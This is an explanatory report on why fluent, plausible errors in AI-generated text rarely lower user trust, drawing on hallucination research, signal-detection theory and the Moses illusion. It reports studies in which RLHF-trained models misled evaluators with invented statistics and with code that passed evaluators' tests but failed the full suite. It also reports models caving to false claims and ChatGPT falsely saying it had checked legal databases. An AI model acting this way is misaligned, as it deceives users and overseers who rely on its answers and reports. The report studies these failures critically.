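# Fluent, plausible errors in AI-generated text and why they rarely reduce user trust

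## What a fluent, plausible error is and how it could affect trust

A fluent, plausible error is a false, unsupported or missing statement in text whose language, form and apparent sense give no sign that anything is wrong. One example is an answer about Napoleon's height, written by an AI system for an experiment in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). It described him as 5 feet 4 inches (1.63 metres) tall, notably shorter than the average man of his era, and often called the "Little Corporal" because of his small stature. The correct version gave his height as 5 feet 6.5 inches (1.69 metres), slightly below average. The grammar and tone of the wrong answer don't distinguish it from the correct one, and it fits the popular belief that Napoleon was tiny. A reader has to know his height or look it up to reject the answer.

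The researchers produced this error on purpose by giving GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the question and the correct answer and telling it to change minor details while keeping the result believable. They also had it write a grossly wrong version, in which Napoleon was 7 feet 2 inches tall and towered over his contemporaries. Readers then rated correct, subtly wrong and grossly wrong answers to a range of general questions. Those who saw no warning label rated 25% of the subtly wrong answers as inaccurate, were unsure about 25%, and took half to be accurate. They rated 48% of the grossly wrong answers as inaccurate, which is higher but still surprisingly low. Readers who have never thought about a question may find an answer only odd, even if it looks absurd to the person who wrote it.

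Garbled output differs from a fluent, plausible error because readers can spot it without knowing anything about the subject. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, a pilot study of machine translation, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) distinguished fluency (how well a translation reads) from adequacy (how much of the original meaning it carries). They called a translation that reads well but carries the wrong meaning "misleading". An obvious absurdity also reads well, but its content shows that it is wrong. After a refusal or a plain "I don't know", users know they don't have an answer. Whether an error seems plausible or absurd depends on the reader, so the same sentence can be a fluent, plausible error to a layperson and an obvious absurdity to a historian.

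A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating such predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the text they learn from has no labels marking statements as true or false, and it defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a model generates. The term is usually used slightly more broadly, for any output presented as fact that is false or that its source does not support. Some philosophers dislike the term because they think a model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything, but the term remains common.

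Hallucinations and fluent, plausible errors overlap but are not the same. The claim that Napoleon was seven feet tall is a hallucination but hardly plausible. Conversely, an answer about a drug's dose may contain only true sentences but omit the one condition that makes the dose dangerous, leaving no false statement for the reader to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats such omissions as a separate error type, alongside contradictions and invented details.

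"Fluency" has two relevant meanings. Linguistic fluency is how grammatical, natural and well formed a text is, while processing fluency is how easily a particular reader takes in the information. The two often go together, but a flawless sentence from a tax code can be hard to follow, and a clearer typeface or a second reading makes a statement easier to process without changing its wording.

### Trust, reliance and perceived reliability

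The standard distinction between trust and reliance comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on what the system produces. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

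Trust and reliance can differ because circumstances often keep people from acting on how much they trust a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A student with an essay due in an hour may paste in an answer she half doubts. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show how often people act on a chatbot's answers, and a log of copied answers is weak evidence of what people think of the chatbot.

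Both too much and too little reliance do damage. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits. They use three measures of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how precisely trust varies with differences in that capability. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system, or to its performance at a particular time. A user who has the same moderate trust in a chatbot's answer to every question may be well calibrated overall but have almost no resolution.

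A system's perceived reliability is how often users believe it is right, which can differ from how often it actually is. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) measures perceived reliability with a ten-item questionnaire. The questionnaire covers more than correctness, including whether a reader can trace claims to sources and whether the system improves when the user corrects it. The study did not establish whether any of the rated answers was true, so its scores cannot show whether users judged correctly. Studies with known true answers can compute a calibration gap, the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the confidence that the model's own probabilities or its accuracy would justify.

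### Why catching every error is not enough

A reader can go wrong by accepting a false statement or by rejecting a correct one, so any fair measure has to count both errors. The hit rate is the share of false statements that a reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct statements that the reader flags. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, combines the two. In this model, the reader has some amount of evidence that each statement is false and flags the statement when that evidence passes a threshold.

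Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between wrong and correct statements on that scale of evidence, in units of their spread. The response criterion, c, is where the reader puts the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimates, in which H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

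d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag statements, and a negative c means the reader flags them readily. Suppose five readers each review ten correct and ten wrong statements.

| Reader | Wrong statements flagged (hits) | Correct statements flagged (false alarms) | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | none | never flags |
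| Distrusts everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | none | always flags |
| Reluctant | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| Suspicious | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Well informed | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2.56 | 0 |

On hit rate alone, the reader who distrusts everything comes first. But that reader also throws out every correct statement and so judges ten of the twenty rightly, exactly as many as the reader who accepts everything. Neither needs to read the statements at all. (The formulas give no number for these two, since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, but equal hit and false-alarm rates always mean zero sensitivity.)

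The suspicious reader catches nearly twice as many errors as the reluctant one, yet both judge fourteen statements correctly and have the same d′. They differ only in how much evidence they want before they object. Anyone who tests a warning label or a training course needs to know whether it changed readers' d′ or the amount of evidence they want, because making people more suspicious raises the hit rate even if they get no better at telling errors from correct statements. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same framework for people whose job is to catch an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

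Signal detection theory can also be applied to the ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected. Readers who saw no warning rated about 9% of the correct answers and 25% of the subtle errors as inaccurate. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.7 and a c of roughly 1.0 for the subtle errors; for the gross errors, d′ is about 1.3. These figures are rough because they pool many readers and treat "unsure" as a failure to flag, but they suggest that readers had some ability to pick out the subtle errors and were reluctant to call any answer inaccurate.

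False alarms can also offset missed errors, so missed errors don't always inflate a system's reputation. If a system gets 90 of 100 statements right, the reluctant reader from the table would doubt 5 of its 10 errors and 9 of its 90 correct statements, and so would believe it is right 86% of the time. That is close to the true 90%, even though the reader missed half of the errors and most of the doubts were about correct statements. The suspicious reader would doubt 54 statements and so would believe the same system is right 46% of the time. A reader can therefore form a fair overall impression of a system despite poor discrimination (the ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones).

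### From the error to the user's trust

An error in AI-generated text cannot affect trust until someone reads it. The reader judges whether the sentence is believable, may check it, and either notices the error or misses it. A reader who notices the error may or may not trust the system less.

The error in the Napoleon answer could fail to affect trust at any of these steps. A hurried reader may skim past the number. Readers also miss wrong details that they know enough to reject, a failure psychologists call a semantic illusion. Users assume that an answer is right when it sounds right, according to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), and few people would look up Napoleon's height just for a conversation. Someone who does may decide that six centimetres hardly matter. If a reader notices one error in four and holds half of those against the system, seven errors in eight have no effect on trust.

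Users can keep trusting a tool after an error either because they don't notice the error or because they notice and excuse it. Help with spotting errors may help the first kind of user but will do little for the second. Excusing an error can also be sensible. One mistake among a hundred good answers is a poor reason to abandon a tool, particularly for work in which mistakes do little harm.

Park and colleagues provide some evidence that noticing an error affects trust. Each of their 800 participants read one AI-written chain of reasoning about the morality of a pictured scene, said whether it contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements. Trust averaged 3.23 for intact reasoning. When the researchers had removed a critical step, 39% of participants reported an error and trust averaged 2.86. When they had inserted invented details,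 66% reported an error and trust averaged 2.22; for contradictions, the figures were 69% and 2.33. Trust fell much further for the errors that most people noticed than for the omissions that most people missed. This is consistent with noticing driving the loss of trust, but people may simply consider inventions and contradictions worse than omissions. A direct question about errors also invites more scrutiny than everyday reading does.

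The evidence on excused errors is mostly self-reported. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used such systems, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. Yet 49% reported that their trust had not changed, while 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. Some excused the system because people make mistakes too. Others said their trust depended on the stakes, and one participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a wrong answer would do no harm. But 14% could not say whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and one wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Trust in this survey probably stayed unchanged partly because people forgave errors and partly because they didn't notice them.

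Martindale and Carpuat's translation experiment was more controlled but left the same ambiguity. Its 89 participants rated their trust in a system over a series of five translations and saw a human translation after each one. When the fourth translation was clumsy but roughly right, average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31, then recovered as soon as a good translation followed. When the fourth was fluent but wrong, trust fell by 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the change in a group that saw only good translations. With about 30 people in each group and a single misleading example, the result is suggestive at best. The researchers also did not test whether participants understood that the machine had misled them. Participants may have missed the error even with the correct meaning in front of them, or noticed it and not minded.

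## Why generated text can be wrong without looking wrong

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text before predicting the next. Suppose it has to complete two sentences, one giving Albert Einstein's birthday and the other that of Ingrid Valmoor, an invented botanist who appears in only a few documents. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

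| Step | "Albert Einstein's birthday is …" | "Ingrid Valmoor's birthday is …" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next token is some day of the month | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| The day that comes up | "14" (0.97) | "12" (0.05) |
| Chance that a month follows | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The month that comes up | "March" (0.99) | "March" (0.10) |
| Probability of the whole date | 0.96 | 0.005 |

In both cases, the model assigns almost all the probability to dates, because its training text contains many examples of how dates are written. Only for Einstein does it have strong evidence for a particular date. But the random draw produces a date for Valmoor too, and "Ingrid Valmoor's birthday is 12 March" is as well formed as the sentence about Einstein. The figure of 0.005 does not appear in the text. Later words also depend on the date already chosen, so the answer may then call her a Pisces, which makes the error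 more coherent.

OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a believable but wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007). A user who asked one chatbot once would have had no reason to suspect an error.

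### Why training leaves errors behind

OpenAI's paper argues that the errors come from fitting a model to the statistics of language, and that they would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Word-by-word writing makes the mechanism easy to see, but the paper argues that it isn't the root cause, since people also speak one word at a time.

The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone with a language model can use it as a sorter by calling a statement valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write badly. On a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, the relation is roughly:

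error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The full version subtracts two terms, which are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells anything. But a person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can't tell it from the 364 wrong ones.

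For arbitrary facts like these, the expected error rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once indicates how many the model never saw. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect that there are many others they haven't seen.

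Other errors are easier to fix. Some repeat mistakes in the training text, and others can be avoided by reasoning step by step. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better reasoning can't supply a birthday that wasn't in the training text, so the model has to look it up or answer "I don't know".

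Müller and colleagues cite a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's researchers reply that hallucination is still avoidable. A system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be of limited use. This leaves open why chatbots don't admit ignorance more often.

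### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

OpenAI's researchers looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On those benchmarks, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

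One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

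This is an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how many hallucinations benchmark scoring causes. It also assumes that developers tune their models to do well on these tests, which seems likely given how prominently they advertise the results. Some evidence suggests that models could judge better when to abstain. After its first stage of training, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less closely after later training. Müller and colleagues cite similar evidence that larger models contain usable signals of their uncertainty. Models may therefore contain much of the information needed for a warning that readers never receive.

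### How human preferences can reward convincing mistakes

That later training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters are the only check on facts in this process. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, and so can score a plausible invention above an admission of ignorance. However, OpenAI's paper credits RLHF and related methods with reducing errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

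*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what raters reward. One group of crowdworkers scored answers for overall quality and another marked specific faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make five models answer in a cautious or an authoritative style, and personally checked about 300 of the answers.

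| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most, although they were instructed to look facts up. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, training on ratings like these would favour an authoritative manner over accuracy. There was preliminary evidence that this had happened. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's models at the same level of rated quality, but the models also differed in other ways.

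In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the output of two small models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. The 35 people who evaluated the answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and they had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model they were judging.

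RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy but made their mistakes much more convincing. Evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers about the passages before training and 65% after it. When the researchers used a more general reward model, built from votes on the public website Chatbot Arena, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%. Acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. In the first of these experiments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing between two options.

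The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' output as on the untrained models', so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The untrained question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which made its errors easy to notice. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong option and backed it with invented statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' simple tests. One of its programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its failure was easy to spot.

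When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. It is less clear how far the result applies to current systems. The models had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by today's standards, and three minutes is very little time to check a long passage. The programming reward also came from two simple automatic tests used in place of human judgement.

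Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on a study, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models abandoned accurate climate answers after users pushed back. Rewarding models for agreement would explain this, but so could other parts of training.

### When wrong answers replace non-answers

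Training that discourages refusals can raise the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers at the same time. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found this pattern in 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, an open scientific project. The models did additions, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and carried out practical jobs such as rescheduling an agenda. The researchers sorted the responses into correct (c), incorrect (i) and avoidant (a), where avoidant covered everything that didn't amount to an answer. They then calculated how often a model that failed to give the right answer gave a wrong one instead of none:

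i / (a + i)

Suppose an early model gets 20 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, and its successor gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. The successor is much more accurate but also gives 50% more wrong answers. Among the questions each model fails to answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly rather than avoids rises from 38% to 90%. The real models changed in this direction. Larger models gave more correct answers, and models trained to follow instructions avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers than the raw versions. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. Models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

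Much of the early models' avoidance was output that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than caution. Later models gave fewer non-answers, and more of these were actual admissions of ignorance, although not consistently. Plausible errors mostly replaced the failures that users could see at a glance, and people didn't reliably catch them. When the researchers asked participants to judge the models' outputs, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers as correct was low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

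The study left out models that use external tools or extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but these examples can't show how common the problems are.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has more recent data on the same question. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is almost the same as Zhou and colleagues' ratio, except that it counts partial answers together with non-answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they were wrong nearly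 as often as they were right.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows that the leading models' scores had risen well above zero by late 2026. The figures below for wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores. GPT-5.5's figures come from Artificial Analysis' older and somewhat easier set of questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
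|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (older questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 still fit the pattern that Zhou and colleagues described, in that they usually gave a wrong answer when they didn't have the right one. Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't fit it, and a sister model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%. Models can therefore become more capable without replacing non-answers with errors. The table also supports OpenAI's point about scoring, since Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first when only right answers count, but Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first when wrong answers are penalized.

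### How often current systems are wrong

The AA-Omniscience figures overstate how often these models err in everyday use, since the questions are hard and the October 2026 version dropped those that had become too easy. OpenAI's own hallucination test gives much lower rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though these numbers need some caution. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company changed them to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. Without those details, outsiders have little basis for comparing OpenAI's rates with those of other companies.

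Error rates also vary widely by subject and by what counts as a failure. Major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases, according to research covered by Randall (2026) in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. Such failures can include refusals and incomplete answers as well as false statements. In the climate study that IBTimes UK covered, accuracy fell to 33.8% on policy analysis. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy, but on multiple-choice questions, which include the right answer among the options. The remaining errors clustered in questions that required probability calculations or involved science that was still changing.

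Everyday questions tend to produce subtler faults. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on topics from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* judged the answers on factual accuracy, consistency, sourcing, timeliness and balance. Many were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, so a reader in Scotland could get an accurate account of the English rules without being told that Scotland's are different.

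### Do the usual tests of a source still work?

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P. D. Magnus discusses five long-standing ways people judge unfamiliar sources: by the source's authority, its style, the plausibility of its claims, its record on matters the reader already knows about, and its agreement with other sources. Magnus argues that chatbots undermine all five, though plausibility can still help readers reject absurd claims.

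An authority has to be knowledgeable about the subject and sincere. Magnus thinks a chatbot can be neither, because it models how people talk and has no independent model of the world. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it couldn't consult.

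The claim about world models is the most contestable part of the argument. Researchers trained a language model on records of the board game Othello and found that it formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that in a chatbot any such representation is mixed in with everything else people have written, and the context of a conversation can override it. But a source doesn't need to understand anything to deserve belief. Magnus believes a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock, and a measured record of accuracy could justify similar trust in a chatbot. However, an overall accuracy rate is little help in judging the answer to a particular question. A user would need a rate for the right model and subject, and the gap between the finance and genetics results suggests that this matters a lot.

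People who learn to sound like physicists usually pick up some physics too, so their style is a clue to what they know. A language model can learn to sound like a physicist from text without learning the physics. Hosking and colleagues' experiment comes close to a direct test of this. With only a hidden instruction, a model could be made to sound like an expert, and its authoritative answers contained more errors than its cautious ones. Answers in complex, technical language had somewhat fewer errors (18.6%) than answers in language suitable for a child (25.0%), but with about 60 answers in each group, the difference is only a few answers. Style was therefore probably a poor guide to accuracy in either direction.

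Readers can still reject claims that are clearly implausible. When Magnus asked about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", ChatGPT once attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which contradicts the thesis's name. Magnus argues that a plausible answer gives no reason for belief, since a chatbot presents guesses and facts in the same way. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023 but is too strong as a general rule. Of the questions each model answered fully on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 7% wrong, compared with about 24% for Claude Fable 5.1. A plausible answer deserves more belief when it comes from a model that often declines to guess, even if another model knows more.

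Testing a chatbot on familiar material is less reliable than testing a person that way. ChatGPT gave Magnus a good account of a well-known argument about values in science, then went badly wrong on an obscure thesis related to it. Zhou and colleagues found that models improved on hard questions while still failing some easy ones, and that there was hardly any level of difficulty at which a user could safely assume the answers were right. Accuracy did fall as questions became harder for people, so difficulty was still a rough guide.

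Magnus also thinks that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than consulting one once. The medical genetics study partly supports him, because different families of models gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, perhaps because their training data overlapped. But asking again would have exposed the error about Kalai's birthday, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. When a model's probability is spread over many possible answers, as in the Valmoor example, repeated attempts will usually disagree. When a model has learned a popular mistake in training, its answers will agree, and other models may give the same answer. Disagreement between answers therefore strongly suggests that at least one is a guess, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are true.

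## Why readers miss errors that contradict what they know

People who can't judge a chatbot's answer by its style or authority can still compare it with what they already know, but they can miss errors that contradict that knowledge. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", although they know that Noah took the animals. This is the Moses illusion, the best-known semantic illusion. It is an example of knowledge neglect, in which people fail to apply relevant knowledge they have.

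Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, summarise three experiments by Erickson and Mattson. In the first, participants gave the illusory answer 52.3% of the time, even though they had the relevant knowledge and had been warned that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. In the second, participants judged whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true or false, and the rate fell to 26.5%. This wording moves the wrong name to the front of the sentence, where it gets more attention. But participants were also judging a statement rather than answering a question, so the name's position may not explain the whole drop. In the third, wrong names closer in meaning to the right one fooled more people, and the illusion disappeared when the wrong name was Nixon.

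Many other questions have the same effect. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball, and what kind of meat is in the McDonald's sandwich known as the Whopper. Researchers often check afterwards that participants know the right name, for instance by asking which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark, so that they can leave out questions a participant lacked the knowledge to reject.

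### Explanations that fail

Readers seem to miss a wrong name in a question, rather than notice it and politely answer the question the speaker must have meant. The politeness explanation is plausible because people generally expect each other to be cooperative in conversation, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reviews Reder and Kusbit's 1991 test of this explanation. Some participants had to ignore wrong words and answer the gist of each question, while others had to take each question literally and say "can't say" if it was distorted. If people noticed the errors and chose to overlook them, reporting an error should have been easier than ignoring it. Instead, participants were faster and made fewer mistakes when they were allowed to ignore the errors.

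Speckmann and Unkelbach made it even easier to object. They gave 98 students in Germany 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. The options for the Ark question were "two", "three", "can't say" and "don't know". The instructions explained that "can't say" was the correct response to an unanswerable question, so participants could choose it without being uncooperative. Yet they gave the illusory answer to 49% of the distorted questions and chose "can't say" for only 39%. In a second experiment, with 200 people online, the researchers replaced "can't say" with the clearer "This question can't be answered in this form". The illusion rate was 53%, and about the same when the researchers counted only questions for which participants could later supply the right name.

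Readers might also miss errors because they don't care enough to think. In two further experiments, which brought the total to 914 participants, some students won 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. Others played for 15 cents or for nothing. Across both experiments, students gave an average of 7.8 illusory answers to the 20 distorted questions with 30 cents at stake and 8.9 with no money at stake. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two experiments, but it was also significant when the researchers combined them.

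Students who could lose money chose "don't know" more often but gave no more correct answers, so even this small improvement did not come from better discrimination. If "don't know" counts as a failure to flag the error, the combined averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 both for the highest stakes and for no stakes. The researchers calculated that they had paid each student about €4 for one fewer illusory answer.

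Readers can miss an error even when they haven't skipped the wrong word. In a review of the research in *Moses and the Ark*, Büttner (2002) notes that Erickson and Mattson's participants read the questions aloud and still missed the errors. Reder and Kusbit timed how long people spent on each word and found that, if anything, they spent longer on the wrong name when they missed the error than when they caught it.

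Readers can miss these errors even when the right answer is easy to recall. Reder and Kusbit had some participants study the relevant facts shortly before the questions, such as that Noah took two animals of each kind. These participants answered faster and more accurately overall but were barely better at catching errors. Büttner lists an illusion rate of 31% for facts that participants had just studied and 35% for facts they had not.

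### How partial matching works

Reder and colleagues concluded that people hear the question correctly and have the right fact available, but compare the two only roughly, which they call partial matching. Kamas and colleagues describe memory as a network in which the words of a question activate the concepts linked to them. If enough activation reaches a stored story, the reader accepts the story as a match and answers from it. Moses and Noah are both old, bearded biblical figures in stories about water, so "Moses" activates much of what "Noah" would. "Nixon" activates nothing in the Ark story. Kamas and colleagues also assume that total activation is limited, so an unrelated name leaves less for the words that fit.

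The same process could let an error through in AI-generated text. Suppose a chatbot writes: "In 1928 Louis Pasteur noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria in one of his culture dishes, a chance observation that led to penicillin." The discoverer was Alexander Fleming, and Pasteur died in 1895. Suppose also that a reader knows both facts, remembers six features of the discoverer of penicillin, and accepts any name that fits at least 60% of them. The features and the threshold are illustrative.

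| What the reader remembers about the discoverer | Fleming | Pasteur | Isaac Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a scientist | fits | fits | fits |
| Studied bacteria | fits | fits | doesn't fit |
| Grew them in a laboratory | fits | fits | doesn't fit |
| Did work that saved many lives | fits | fits | doesn't fit |
| Came from Britain | fits | doesn't fit | fits |
| Worked in the twentieth century | fits | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
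| Share that fits | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Reader's response | accepts | accepts | notices the error |

The mould, the dish, the year and the drug all belong to the true story, so they bring it to mind whichever name appears. The year is also evidence against Pasteur, but only for a reader who thinks about when he lived. A reader with a threshold of 80% would catch the error, but might also balk at a correct sentence that described the discoverer in an unfamiliar way, such as "a farmer's son from Ayrshire".

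Kamas and colleagues think partial matching is normal and useful because people rarely meet information in exactly the form in which they stored it. They recognise friends who have changed their hair and understand questions that use new words for old facts. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man who remembered things exactly as he had encountered them and had trouble recognising faces and voices on the telephone because they kept changing.

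Names that sound alike make the comparison even harder. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, found that people usually accepted a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong said on the moon, although they knew he was a jazz musician. The illusion was strongest for names close in both sound and meaning. One example replaces Andrew Johnson, whom Congress impeached in 1868, with Lyndon Johnson, who also became president after an assassination. According to Büttner's summary, participants responded correctly to 91% of questions with an unrelated name, 70% of those with a name close in meaning, and 51% of those with a name close in both respects.

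Language models probably make many errors of this kind, because a model that lacks the right name tends to produce one that appears in similar texts. If it gets the discoverer of penicillin wrong, it is much more likely to write "Pasteur" than "Nixon". The errors a model is most likely to make may therefore be among the hardest for a knowledgeable reader to notice.

### Why closer attention helps so little

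Drawing attention to the wrong name seems at first to help people notice it. Büttner describes an experiment by Brédart and Modolo in which people judged statements as true or false. The illusion rate was 9% for wording like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", compared with 34% when the wording emphasised another part of the statement.

Kamas and colleagues suspected that emphasis mainly makes people more willing to object. They tested this in a series of experiments that compared responses to distorted and correct questions, and they calculated sensitivity separately from willingness to call a question distorted.

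| What the researchers did | Illusion rate without it | Illusion rate with it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the right name in capitals in facts that participants studied beforehand | 29% | 24% | No significant gain in sensitivity |
| Had participants look for errors without answering the questions | 37% | 38% | Readier to object, no significant gain in sensitivity |
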